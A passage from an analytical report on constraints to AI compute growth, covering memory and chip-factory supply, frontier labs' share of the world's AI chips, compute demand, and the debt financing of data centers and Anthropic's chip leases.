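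When memory makers switch production to HBM, they make less ordinary DRAM for everyone else. Each gigabyte of HBM uses three to four times as much wafer area as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM. Nvidia's B300 chip carries 288 gigabytes of HBM, so each chip displaces about 860 to 1,150 gigabytes of ordinary DRAM, enough for 72 to 96 phones with 12 gigabytes each.

Some DRAM prices rose by more than 600% in 2025, according to CNAS, and prices for NAND flash, which stores data long-term, rose by more than 300%. If makers had increased output by 20% in response to a 600% price rise, the one-year elasticity would have been about 0.03:

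20 ÷ 600 ≈ 0.03

That price rise applies only to some kinds of memory, so the elasticity for the whole market is probably higher. It would be 0.2 if average prices had only doubled. Either way, total memory output responded very little in the first year.

The effect on consumers appeared in 2026. In May, CNAS reported that analysts expected the phone market to shrink by 13% that year and the PC market by 11%. Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (December 2026) gives a worse forecast from the market researcher IDC, which expects shipments of both phones and PCs to fall by about 14% in 2026 and to fall again in 2027. IDC also expects the average smartphone price to rise by about 29% in 2026. The number of phones under $200 is falling fastest, from 533 million in 2025 to an expected 180 million or so in 2027. This probably explains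 part of the rise in the average price, since losing the cheapest models raises the average even if other phones cost the same.

IDC says supply agreements and orders for AI already take about half of available memory capacity. If so, AI companies could at most double their memory supply by taking the rest, and they could never take all of it because cars, phones and ordinary servers would still need some. If AI's use of memory grew as fast as its computing power, a doubling would cover only about nine months of growth. Taking memory from phones and computers helped a great deal in 2024 and 2025, but it can't support several more years of growth.

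After that, growth depends on new memory fabs. Memory makers cut investment in 2023 and 2024, when they were losing money, and have only recently increased it. SK Hynix's chief executive has said the shortage could last until 2030. Epoch AI expects memory to remain a bottleneck through 2027.

### Do prepayments and long contracts help?

Long contracts could matter most for memory makers, which have good reason to fear a glut. The industry had more than 20 significant producers in the 1990s, and repeated gluts drove most of them into bankruptcy or takeovers. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, and even for the EUV machines, which would shift some of the risk from SK Hynix to its customers.

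The imaginary $1 billion factory described earlier would be worth only about $460 million if prices stayed ordinary, so customers would have to guarantee about $540 million to make it worth building whatever happened to the boom. As with turbines, a deposit of 10 or 15% would leave the maker with most of the loss, so an offer to pay for a whole production line is much more persuasive to the maker than an ordinary order.

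TSMC has plenty of cash, so confidence that a customer will still be there in five years matters more to it than the customer's money. Customers have booked its 2-nanometer capacity through 2028, and they booked the whole output of a fourth Arizona fab before construction started. But a booking protects TSMC only if cancelling would cost the customer a lot, which depends on whether the customer could pay. TSMC's spending has risen mostly because its own checks convinced it that the demand was real. There is less evidence that prepayments caused the increase.

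Builders can't finish a fab within a year, even with a contract in place, because they still have to construct the clean rooms and install the machines. In the meantime, contracts can make supply less flexible. CNAS notes that long-term contracts tie up so much existing capacity that a buyer without one may be unable to get more at any price.

### More chips or better chips?

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Epoch AI's figure of 3.3 times a year covers growth in the total stock since 2022, including the surge of 2023. Both figures measure computing power in H100-equivalents, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines as a chip's rated operations per second divided by an H100's. A Google TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100s. The figures include chips waiting for installation,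 so they don't show how much computing power is running.

The performance of individual AI chips has improved by about 1.6 times a year since 2015. If that trend still holds, the number of chips sold must be growing by a little over half each year:

2.5 ÷ 1.6 ≈ 1.56

On that estimate, better chips and more chips contribute about equally to the growth in computing power, but the balance has varied a lot from year to year. Epoch AI's quarterly sales figures for Nvidia's and Google's chips add up to about 660,000 chips in the third quarter of 2023 and 1.62 million a year later. That is 2.5 times as many chips, with 2.6 times as much total computing power, so nearly all the growth came from selling more chips.

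In 2025, by contrast, better chips contributed more to the growth in computing power than extra spending did, because Nvidia's Blackwell chips replaced the H100. Between the last quarters of 2024 and 2025, spending on AI chips rose from about $38.5 billion to $60.1 billion, or 1.56 times, according to the data Epoch AI uses to track performance per dollar. Each dollar bought about 1.8 times as much computing power, so quarterly purchases of computing power grew about 2.8 times.

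In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped 65% more of Google's chips than in the previous quarter. The combined computing power of the chips shipped doubled, so the average chip was about 1.2 times as powerful. Quarterly figures can jump when a new chip model arrives, so this is weak evidence about the trend.

However, a better chip often needs more factory capacity. The B300 has more than twice as much memory as Nvidia's older H200, and the four designers' spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025. Counting chips alone therefore understates how much the factories expanded. If the factories stopped expanding, computing power would still grow, but by less than 1.6 times a year, because designers could no longer add as much silicon and memory to each new model.

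### Grades

Lower expected profits would affect the chip supply chain slowly. A fab's owner has already paid most of its cost when it opens, so it makes sense to keep running it even if prices fall a long way. Wei said in November 2025 that demand was about three times what TSMC could produce. Some of that demand was probably inflated, but orders could still fall a good deal before lines stood idle, and phone makers would take some of the free capacity. On the day of the October 2026 earnings call, Asian chip shares fell sharply over interest rates, doubts about funding and calls to slow AI development, but TSMC kept its spending plan for the year. One day's fall is weak evidence of how TSMC would respond to a lasting one. A lasting fall in profits would probably lead TSMC and the memory makers to delay new fabs, which would reduce supply from about 2029.

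These grades assume that customers offer more and that suppliers expect the higher demand to last.

| Link | After one year | After three years | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge logic | Barely responds, since the lines are full, though AI can take some wafers from other products | Responds partly, as new fabs open | Responds strongly if TSMC still trusts the demand |
| EUV machines | Barely respond; buyers mostly compete for the same machines | Respond partly, and may be the tightest limit | Probably respond, if ASML's suppliers also expand |
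| Advanced packaging | Responds noticeably | Responds strongly | Responds strongly |
| HBM | Responds by taking wafers from phones and computers, with much less left to take after 2026 | Responds partly, as new fabs open | Responds strongly, with a risk of a glut |
| All memory | Barely responds | Responds partly | Responds strongly, with a risk of a glut |

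## Can frontier labs get more computing power without more being built?

A frontier lab can increase its computing power for a while without waiting for new fabs or power plants. Others use most of the world's AI chips, and a lab that pays more can rent chips that another company would otherwise have used.

### Why one buyer can get more when the world can't

Imagine that the world has 100 units of AI computing power and one lab rents 12 of them. The lab wants more, and its bidding raises the rental price by 10%. If world supply has a one-year elasticity of 0.1, the higher price brings only 1 new unit into service. But it also leads the other users to give up, say, 5% of their 88 units, or 4.4. The lab gets both and grows by 45%:

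(1 + 4.4) ÷ 12 = 0.45

The lab's elasticity is therefore 45 ÷ 10 = 4.5, compared with 0.1 for the world. The 5% is an assumption, but if other users gave up only 1%, the lab's elasticity would still be about 1.6.

The lab's gain from outbidding other users shrinks considerably as its share of computing power grows. If the lab rents 80 units, the other users have only 20, and they free just 1 unit by giving up 5%. The lab then gets 2 more units and grows by 2.5%, an elasticity of 0.25.

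### How much of the world's computing power the labs use

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. OpenAI is the easiest lab to measure because it disclosed the power capacity of the data centers it rents: 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumed that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling, then divided the power by what each type of chip needs to get about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. As a check, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) uses OpenAI's reported 2025 cloud spending of $16.3 billion and typical rental prices to get 1.6 million.

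The world total is less certain. Chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but customers had not yet installed all of them. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were working and OpenAI had 11% of them. If it takes six months, about 12 million were working and OpenAI had 14%.

In September Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gave estimates for the five developers with the most computing power:

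| Lab | Best estimate, end of 2025 (million H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Share of 16 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 6% |
| xAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 4% |

The best estimates add up to 6.1 million, which is 38% of 16 million but 51% of 12 million. So the five labs probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power, unless new chips take around six months to come into use. The ranges for Google and Meta are wide because both companies own far more chips than their labs use, and neither publishes the share its lab uses. The Anthropic estimate relies on a memo to investors from OpenAI, a rival with some reason to skew the number.

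Everyone else's share includes the computing power used by customers of cloud companies, smaller AI developers, and businesses running open-weight models, which anyone can download. It also includes what Meta and Google use to choose posts and advertisements for their users.

### How long labs can outgrow the world

Epoch AI illustrates how quickly the leading labs could use up this room. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's computing power and quadruple theirs every year, as OpenAI did in 2024 and 2025, while the world's total triples. Their share then grows by a third each year, doubling in about two and a half years and passing 80% within five. The table shows the calculation, with the world's starting total set at 100.

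| Year | World total | The two labs | Their share | Part of that year's new chips they need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20 | 20% | |
| 1 | 300 | 80 | 27% | 30% |
| 2 | 900 | 320 | 36% | 40% |
| 3 | 2,700 | 1,280 | 47% | 53% |
| 4 | 8,100 | 5,120 | 63% | 71% |
| 5 | 24,300 | 20,480 | 84% | 95% |

In year six the labs would need more chips than exist. The last column matters because cloud customers often sign contracts for several years, so it is hard for the labs to get chips already in use. But while the world's total triples each year, two-thirds of all chips at the end of a year are new, and the labs can grow quickly by getting a larger share of those.

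More recent figures suggest that the labs have less time before they run out of chips. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Epoch AI, November 2026) that the world's computing capacity grew by a factor of 2.6 in a year. At that rate, two labs that kept quadrupling their computing power every year would together hold 73% of the world's capacity after three years and run out in the fourth. Google, Meta and xAI also want to expand, which would use up the remaining capacity sooner.

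Once a few labs use most of the world's AI chips, their computing power can grow only about as fast as the total supply. Epoch AI calculates that for the labs' computing power to keep quadrupling every year after that, AI capital spending would have to more than double annually, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It thinks this would be feasible only if AI greatly sped up economic growth. If spending stayed flat, total computing power would still increase each year.

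### Signs that labs are outbidding other users

The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, even though the world's supply was growing quickly. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic and OpenAI were the most likely cause.

Anthropic and OpenAI had the money to buy more computing power. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) found that their combined annualized revenue rose from $30 billion at the start of the year to $105 billion in August. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Josh You, estimates that spending on computing is growing fourfold each year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Computing power grows at a slightly different rate from spending, because better chips increase the amount each dollar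 buys and higher rental prices reduce it.

The clearest case of a lab getting chips from a rival is Anthropic's agreement in spring 2026 to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of its successor, Colossus 2. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* gives the price as $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, paid to SpaceX, which now owns xAI. That is $15 billion a year, more than twice Anthropic's cloud bill for 2025.

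If the payment covered Colossus 1 alone, it would work out at about $5.70 an hour for each H100-equivalent:

15 billion ÷ (300,000 × 8,760 hours) ≈ 5.7

The true price is lower because Anthropic also gets part of Colossus 2. If that part were as large as Colossus 1, the price would be about $2.85, still above the $2.40 that Dylan Patel described as the high end for an H100. Morningstar describes the capacity as dormant. To the extent that the chips were idle, the deal increased the amount of computing in use without any construction and without taking chips from another user.

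Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, according to 钛媒体's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元*, a Chinese news report on the company's filing for its stock market listing. That was 58% of revenue, up from 48% in the second quarter. About $5 billion of it paid for short-term computing, which Anthropic said "currently costs significantly more" than its multi-year deals. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that revenue rose from $11.6 billion to $17 billion between those quarters. Spending on computing and infrastructure therefore rose by roughly 78% in three months, from about $5.6 billion.

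Some of that increase went to higher prices. If short-term computing cost twice as much as long-term computing, the $5 billion bought what $2.5 billion would have bought under a long-term contract. In that case, Anthropic's computing power grew by about 32%, assuming it had no short-term deals in the second quarter. It probably had some, so the growth was probably higher. By comparison, the world's supply grows by about 27% a quarter, or 2.6-fold a year.

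Labs inside larger companies can get chips without bidding for them. About half of Google's AI computing goes to its cloud business, so Google can choose whether to rent chips to a competitor or give them to DeepMind. Meta moved more of its computing toward frontier AI in late 2025, but it will not easily take chips from the systems that choose its advertisements, because those systems earn most of its money.

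A single lab can therefore get more computing power within about a year by paying more, and in 2026 this happened within months. Paying more will bring in less extra computing power as the leading labs' share of the total grows, probably before 2030.

### Does demand exceed supply?

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) compares the growth of supply and demand using tokens, the pieces of words that a model reads and writes. Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla estimated supply by calculating how many tokens the world's 3.4 million Nvidia Blackwell chips could write each second if they all ran Kimi K2.6, a large open-weight model. These chips made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

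A chip has to do arithmetic and move data from memory, and the slower task limits its speed. Emberson and Sevilla calculated the time for each task and adjusted their model to fit 111 real tests. For a request with 8,000 tokens of input, a rack of 72 GB200 chips could write about 400,000 tokens per second, and all the Blackwell chips together about 20 billion. That total fell to 6 billion with 25,000 tokens of input, which is typical of coding agents, and to 500 million with 128,000. They estimate that this capacity grows about 3.4-fold a year.

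Demand is much harder to estimate. If every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Apple or Meta, together they would need between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second. Google's token volume has been growing about tenfold a year, and so has an estimate for all providers. If demand grows tenfold a year and supply 3.4 times, the ratio of demand to supply nearly triples each year. For typical coding requests, the high estimate of demand would overtake supply in about five months, and the low estimate in about three years.

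The tenfold figure is the weakest part of the comparison. It counts tokens that companies produced, so they must have had enough chips to produce them. Some of the growth must have come from smaller models, more efficient software, or moving chips from research to serving customers. The figure therefore doesn't show that demand for a model of a fixed size grows tenfold, and Emberson and Sevilla acknowledge that they don't know how large the models were. Supply for some kinds of work is also growing faster than they estimated. Li puts the growth in capacity to run AI agents at 4.6 times in a year.

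Revenue gives a more cautious comparison. Azhar (2026) estimates in *Madness and mayhem* that annualized AI revenue was $345 billion in November, 4.2 times its level a year earlier. Dividing 4.2 by the 2.6-fold growth in computing capacity suggests that each unit of capacity earned about 60% more than before. This probably understates growth in demand, because companies can't earn revenue from customers they have no capacity to serve.

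Besides what the hyperscalers have told investors, there is direct evidence of a shortage. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that Anthropic's paying customers ran into usage limits and outages in April. Anthropic capped use at peak hours, and OpenAI responded by saying it would double its own limits. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was willing to lose some customers rather than buy too much computing power, because he saw "no hedge on earth" against demand falling short.

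Emberson and Sevilla expected a computing shortage to raise the price of tokens from large models. But Nolan reports that lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's third-quarter revenue by about $600 million compared with the second quarter. So far, the shortage has raised the price labs pay for computing more clearly than the price they charge for their models.

### How unmet demand cushions construction

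When customers want more computing power than companies can supply, demand can fall somewhat before any data center has spare capacity. Suppose customers want 130 units at today's rental price, but only 100 exist. The unmet demand for 30 units leads to waiting lists, usage caps and slow service. If demand falls by 10%, customers want 117 units, so unmet demand shrinks from 30 units to 17. Every chip stays busy, and builders have almost as much reason to build as before. Short-term rental prices would probably start falling at this point, because fewer buyers would be desperate.

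The waiting list disappears when demand has fallen by 23%, to 100 units. After that, owners have to lower their prices generally or leave chips idle. By Patel's figures, the highest rental price could fall from $2.40 an hour to $1.40, the full cost of an H100. If customers spend a fixed amount on computing whatever it costs, prices would fall to $1.40 once customers wanted only 58 units at the old price, 55% below where demand began. Buying another H100 would stop paying for itself only at that point, but owners would keep running the chips they already had.

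Growth in demand would then refill the waiting list. If demand grows tenfold a year and supply grows 3.4-fold, the ratio of demand to supply recovers from a permanent halving of demand in about eight months. With the slower growth in Azhar's and Li's figures, 4.2-fold for revenue and 2.6-fold for capacity, it takes about 17 months. Both are shorter than the time it takes to build a fab. The arithmetic is the same whether demand falls because customers lose interest or because of a tax.

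Unmet demand may protect construction less than waiting lists suggest. A startup that asks three cloud companies for the same chips appears on three waiting lists, and it leaves all of them once it finds a supplier. TSMC's customers inflated their orders in a similar way during the pandemic. Builders also care about demand two or three years ahead, so they could cancel projects if a fall in demand looked permanent, even while every existing chip was still busy.

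The labs would absorb much of the loss first. They could drop short-term computing fairly quickly, and inter.capital, an investment site, says either side can leave the Colossus contract with 90 days' notice. Their long-term commitments are much harder to escape. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic's total planned spending equals about 14 years of spending at the third-quarter rate. But Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, as *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out. If demand weakened, the owners of those data centers would keep collecting the agreed payments for as long as Anthropic could make them.

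## Are investors and lenders the real limit?

Anthropic can honor its long contracts only while it has money, and lenders have advanced tens of billions of dollars relying on those contracts. Much larger companies now need lenders too. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon, Google and Meta each spent more cash than their businesses brought in, so construction depends more than it used to on how profitable investors and lenders expect AI to be.

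### Spending, cash and debt

The four largest hyperscalers raised their spending plans during 2026, according to figures collected by Fitzgerald. The third-quarter figure for Microsoft comes from *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026).

| Company | Capex, third quarter of 2026 | Plan for 2026, as of January | Plan for 2026, as of October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | $200 billion | $220 billion |
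| Google | $51.4 billion | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | Over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | $210 billion | Over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

The companies have not yet given figures for their 2027 spending, but Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Google expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend about $1 trillion combined that year.

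Free cash flow is the cash a business generates minus its capex. The four companies' combined free cash flow was $62 billion over the 12 months to September 2026, down from $209 billion a year earlier. Amazon's fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion. Google's was minus $9.1 billion in the third quarter, partly because it paid a European fine and bought an inventory of chips it plans to sell.

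Companies are borrowing to fill the gap. In *Who pays for the AI revolution?*, Brill (2026), a bond manager at the investment firm Invesco, counts about $99 billion in bonds from Amazon in 2026, $80 billion from Google's parent Alphabet, and $25 billion each from Meta and Oracle. Brill writes that Microsoft had issued none, but Moltzen (2026), in *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout's Debt Challenge*, links to a filing for new Microsoft bonds. By Moltzen's count, Microsoft, Oracle, Meta and Alphabet borrowed $50 billion plus €15 billion in the eight days from October 29.

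The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, estimates that companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt for advanced computing by October 2026, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*, reports that this borrowing now makes up about 31% of the investment-grade bonds that nonfinancial companies issue, up from under 6%. Rating agencies consider investment-grade borrowers unlikely to default.

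So far the hyperscalers can carry their debt. According to Brill, they have added $365 billion of debt since the end of 2024, while their annual earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization rose by $323 billion. This measure overstates their financial strength because it excludes depreciation, and they are mostly buying chips that lose their value within about six years. Brill expects their free cash flow to reach a low of about minus $200 billion in 2027 and turn positive by 2029. That forecast depends on capex growth slowing and on earnings growing 30% a year, which would more than double them in three years.

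### Why capital arrives quickly and leaves faster

A large company can sell bonds in days, much faster than any maker of turbines or chips can respond to a better offer. At Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per GW, the $50 billion from that one week would pay for about 1.3 GW of data centers, which would take a year or more to build.

Builders can also afford to pay lenders more. In the Carnegie model, a full 100 MW site earns nearly $200 million a month at first, or about $24 billion a year per GW. If a builder borrowed the entire $38 billion, one extra percentage point of interest would cost $380 million in the first year, less than 2% of that revenue. On notes due in 2046, Oracle pays 8.65% and Microsoft pays 6.15%, a gap that would cost about 4% of revenue. Builders therefore have more reason to worry about whether anyone will lend to them than about the interest rate.

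Lenders can stop lending quickly because they have little to gain from good news. Someone who lends at 8.5% earns 8.5% however well AI does, but may lose the whole loan if AI does badly. When default starts to look likely, many lenders would rather refuse a loan than charge a higher rate.

A small change in lenders' terms can have a large effect on a developer. For example, a developer with $1 billion of its own money can build $10 billion worth of data centers if lenders cover 90% of the cost. If the lenders become nervous and cover only 70%, it can build $3.3 billion worth, or two-thirds less, even though its sites and customers are the same. If the lenders relaxed again, the developer's plans could triple within weeks, but the transformers would arrive no sooner, so changes in lending can stop construction much faster than they can speed it up.

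Data center owners can also stop late in construction, because servers and networking account for $26 billion of the $38 billion cost and usually arrive at the end. If expected profits fell until a finished 1 GW site was worth only $25 billion, an owner who had already spent $12 billion on the building would lose less by leaving it empty than by spending another $26 billion to equip it. Owners of chip factories and power plants don't have this option, because they have paid for nearly all of the plant by the time it is ready.

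Signed contracts slow spending cuts. At the end of September, Google had committed to $924 billion of future purchases, according to Fitzgerald, and had another $152 billion in leases that had not yet started and other obligations.

### How lenders financed Anthropic's chips

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines how Anthropic got a large amount of computing power without having the money to buy it. In November 2025, when its annualized revenue was less than $9 billion, Anthropic announced that it would invest $50 billion in US computing infrastructure. By August 2026 lenders had provided or committed nearly $50 billion of debt, much of it arranged before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply that spring.

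The larger part, $34.5 billion, pays for more than 1 GW of Google's AI chips (TPUs), which Broadcom helps to make. The borrower is a special purpose vehicle, a company that exists only for this transaction. It buys racks of chips, leases them to Anthropic for five years, and repays the lenders from the lease payments. The racks are collateral in case Anthropic stops paying. The lenders, led by funds managed by the investment firm Apollo, release the money in about 16 stages as racks arrive, so the debt grows roughly as the equipment is delivered.

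The debt has three parts, called tranches:

| Tranche | Amount | Interest rate | If Anthropic defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 point above US Treasury bonds | Repaid before B, with Broadcom covering shortfalls |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Repaid before B, with Broadcom covering shortfalls |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | Repaid last, with no help from Broadcom |

After a default, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the racks sold. If the sale doesn't raise enough to repay A1 and A2, Broadcom pays the difference, up to a reported $29 billion.

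If Anthropic defaulted while the vehicle owed the full $34.5 billion, and the racks sold for half of that, the A1 and A2 lenders would receive all $17.25 billion and still be owed $12.75 billion, which Broadcom would pay. The B lenders would get nothing unless the racks sold for more than $30 billion, or 87% of the debt. The vehicle will probably never owe the full amount, because Anthropic starts making payments before the last racks arrive.

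### What the gap in interest rates measures

The B lenders charge 2.75 percentage points more than the A2 lenders. A2 has Broadcom's promise and is also repaid first, so Epoch AI treats the gap as the most the promise could lower the interest rate. On $24 billion, that is at most $660 million a year.

The gap also gives a rough idea of how risky lenders consider Anthropic. If a default would wipe out the B lenders completely while leaving A2 untouched, the higher rate would compensate them for about a 2.5% chance of default each year:

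1 − (1.0575 ÷ 1.085) ≈ 0.025

Lenders usually want extra reward for taking a risk, so the chance of default they have in mind may be lower. It could be higher if they expect to recover part of their money.

However, the gap doesn't show how much Anthropic could have borrowed without Broadcom. Finding lenders for $4.5 billion at 8.5% is much easier than finding them for $34.5 billion, and some insurers and pension funds may avoid unbacked loans to a young company at any interest rate. Broadcom's promise may have done more to increase the amount Anthropic could borrow than to lower its interest rate.

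### The five data centers

The other $15.2 billion pays for the buildings. At each of five sites, a project company borrows money to construct a data center and leases it to the cloud company Fluidstack, which in turn supplies Anthropic. Google has agreed to protect lenders against part of the loss if Fluidstack stops paying rent. Dividing each site's debt by its capacity gives the last column:

| Site | Developer | Capacity | Debt | Debt per MW |
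|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner | TeraWulf | 378 MW | $3.2 billion | $8.5 million |
| Barber Lake | Cipher | 207 MW | $1.7 billion | $8.4 million |
| Abernathy | Fluidstack joint venture | 168 MW | $1.3 billion | $7.7 million |
| River Bend | Hut 8 | 245 MW | $3.25 billion | $13.3 million |
| Meridian Arc | Next Frontier and Fluidstack | 430 MW | $5.7 billion | $13.3 million |
| Total | | 1,428 MW | $15.2 billion | $10.6 million |

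Epoch AI usually estimates that buildings, land and utility works cost $12 million per MW, so lenders may be covering nearly nine-tenths of that.

The debt for Lake Mariner pays 7.75%, two percentage points more than the A2 tranche, even though Google backs the rent. Epoch AI suggests that lenders are charging more because construction could be delayed and because Google's support is limited, beginning only when each lease does. TeraWulf has promised to fund the completion of the buildings, but it is much smaller than Google. Physical delays can therefore make borrowing more expensive. Moltzen links to a report that the debt of another company, Edged Compute, was downgraded after a delay in getting power.

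Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on computing power for frontier labs. The Anthropic deals are good evidence that lenders will commit money years before the revenue exists. But Anthropic was one of the strongest borrowers among AI companies, and it had two rich suppliers willing to help. If lenders turned down a smaller lab, there would be no deal to study.

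### Does suppliers' backing spread the risk?

Insurers, private credit funds and banks provide most of the cash, and each can lose only what it lent. Broadcom and Google provide little of it. The arrangement does spread the risk that Anthropic alone fails, for instance because a rival takes its customers. If that happened, Broadcom could probably lease the racks to someone else and lose little.

If demand fell across the industry, however, Anthropic would struggle to pay just as the resale price of racks collapsed, so Broadcom would owe the most when its own chip sales were falling. Google would face claims on data centers while its cloud business weakened. Many lenders provide the cash, but a few suppliers bear the risk of an industry-wide slump.

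*美联储重磅报告* (樊志菁, 2026), a Chinese summary of the Fed's November report, describes similar arrangements in which chip designers guarantee the resale value of the chips that back their customers' loans. The designers often own shares in those customers, which the Fed calls circular financing. The Fed counts more than $3 trillion of obligations that do not appear as debt at seven large companies, including more than $1 trillion in leases that have not yet started.

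That total is less alarming than it sounds because it adds up the largest possible payments without discounting those due years from now. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *How to Read an AI Headline*, rebuilt the total from the companies' filings and found that most of it is the companies' own leases and orders. About 4%, or some $120 billion, is guarantees for other companies. Nvidia has promised up to $105 billion for a campus in Ohio, so if the 4% includes that promise, the guarantees are highly concentrated. Nvidia would pay only if the tenant defaulted, and the maximum declines over 20 years.

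Suppliers could also reach a limit on how much they can credibly promise to pay. Broadcom, Apollo and the investment firm Blackstone want to use the same structure for more than 20 GW of computing power by 2028. If the first $29 billion promise covers 1 to 1.4 GW, promises on the same terms for 20 GW would total roughly $400 billion to $580 billion. Lenders would have good reason to doubt that Broadcom could pay that much in a crash, so other suppliers would have to join in or the labs would have to borrow more on their own credit.

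Fed governor Michael Barr warned that it is "hard to know where risk resides", which can worsen selloffs. The largest US bank holding companies have nearly $1 trillion of exposure to technology firms, data center developers, utilities and the funds that lend to them. In the Fed's autumn survey of 23 people at financial firms, 87% named AI as a notable risk to the financial system, up from 50% in the spring.

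### Epoch AI's lead-time estimate

In 2025 Epoch AI published an argument that growth in AI computing power would soon slow even if investors stayed optimistic. It begins with a careful investor, who raises spending in stages. Going from $1 billion to $1 trillion in one step would be ruinous if AI proved unprofitable. Going to $10 billion, then $100 billion, then $1 trillion lets the investor check the returns at each stage. If the returns disappoint after the second stage, the loss is about $110 billion.

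Checking takes time, though, because investors learn little until the new computing power is running, and bigger projects take longer to finish. Epoch AI estimated how long a lab has to wait at each scale of investment:

| Main constraint | Lab's investment in computing | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | About zero |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
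| Building a data center | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Building a very large data center or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Each tenfold increase in investment adds about a year to lead times. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of computing power in 2025, and that stock was growing about 2.2 times a year. At that pace it would have reached $1 trillion by around 2030, but Epoch AI expected longer lead times to delay this until around 2035.

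One extra year of delay per tenfold increase can add up to five years because the delays accumulate. Growing from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes a little over five steps of 2.2 times each. If the first step takes a year, and a step takes two years once the stock is ten times larger, the full increase takes nine or ten years.

Epoch AI acknowledges that the estimate is uncertain. Lead times might rise by only four months per tenfold increase. Builders can shorten them by starting on permits before the money arrives, and investors might find ways to judge returns before a system is running. Epoch AI also notes that labs could keep expanding their largest training runs fivefold a year for another year or two by using a bigger share of their chips for training.

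### What happened to spending afterwards

Spending has not slowed yet. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that hyperscalers spent $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, close to the $155.1 billion that Epoch AI had projected from the trend. If the trend continues, they will spend more than $1 trillion in 2027. OpenAI's spending on computing is growing about threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold, both faster than the 2.2-fold growth in the 2025 estimate, partly because the labs are taking a larger share of the world's chips.

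The staged-investment argument seems to be the weaker half. Investors did not wait for one stage to finish before paying for the next. Lenders committed money to Anthropic's racks before it had the revenue to pay for them. Companies also sign leases for data centers that won't open for years. Meta, for example, has agreed to rent sites in Texas from 2028 and in Louisiana from 2029. Investors can also judge returns by the AI revenue from chips already running, which has grown about fourfold in a year, so they can fund the next data center without waiting to see what the last one earns.

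Lead times are still long. But the step from $30 billion to $300 billion accounts for more than half of the total increase in the table, and it assumes that a lab has to wait for a new chip factory from the day it decides to expand. TSMC already has nearly 20 plants under construction because it expected such orders. A lab's wait is shorter if suppliers build ahead of their customers, but if they guess too low, the wait is longer and the growth that Epoch AI expected to end in 2025 or soon after could still slow down around 2028.

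### Have nervous markets stopped construction?

Investors were already uneasy in 2025. In January, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of market value in a day after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap, capable model. In October, Meta's shares fell about 11% after it said its spending would grow faster in 2026. A year later, its quarterly spending was 80% higher. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, controls most of its votes, so shareholders can sell but can't force him to change its spending plans.

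The reactions in October 2026 were larger. According to Chittum, Alphabet fell almost 13% in its worst trading day ever, losing $500 billion in market value, and Amazon fell about 7%. Microsoft, which also reported heavy spending, rose about 4%. Alphabet had left its 2026 spending plan unchanged, so a bigger capex plan for that year can't explain the fall. Its earnings missed expectations, and search revenue growth slowed from 17% in the previous quarter to 12%. Investors seem to be punishing companies whose other businesses are weakening, which makes sense when those businesses pay for the data centers. Any effect on plans for 2027 won't be clear until the companies next report.

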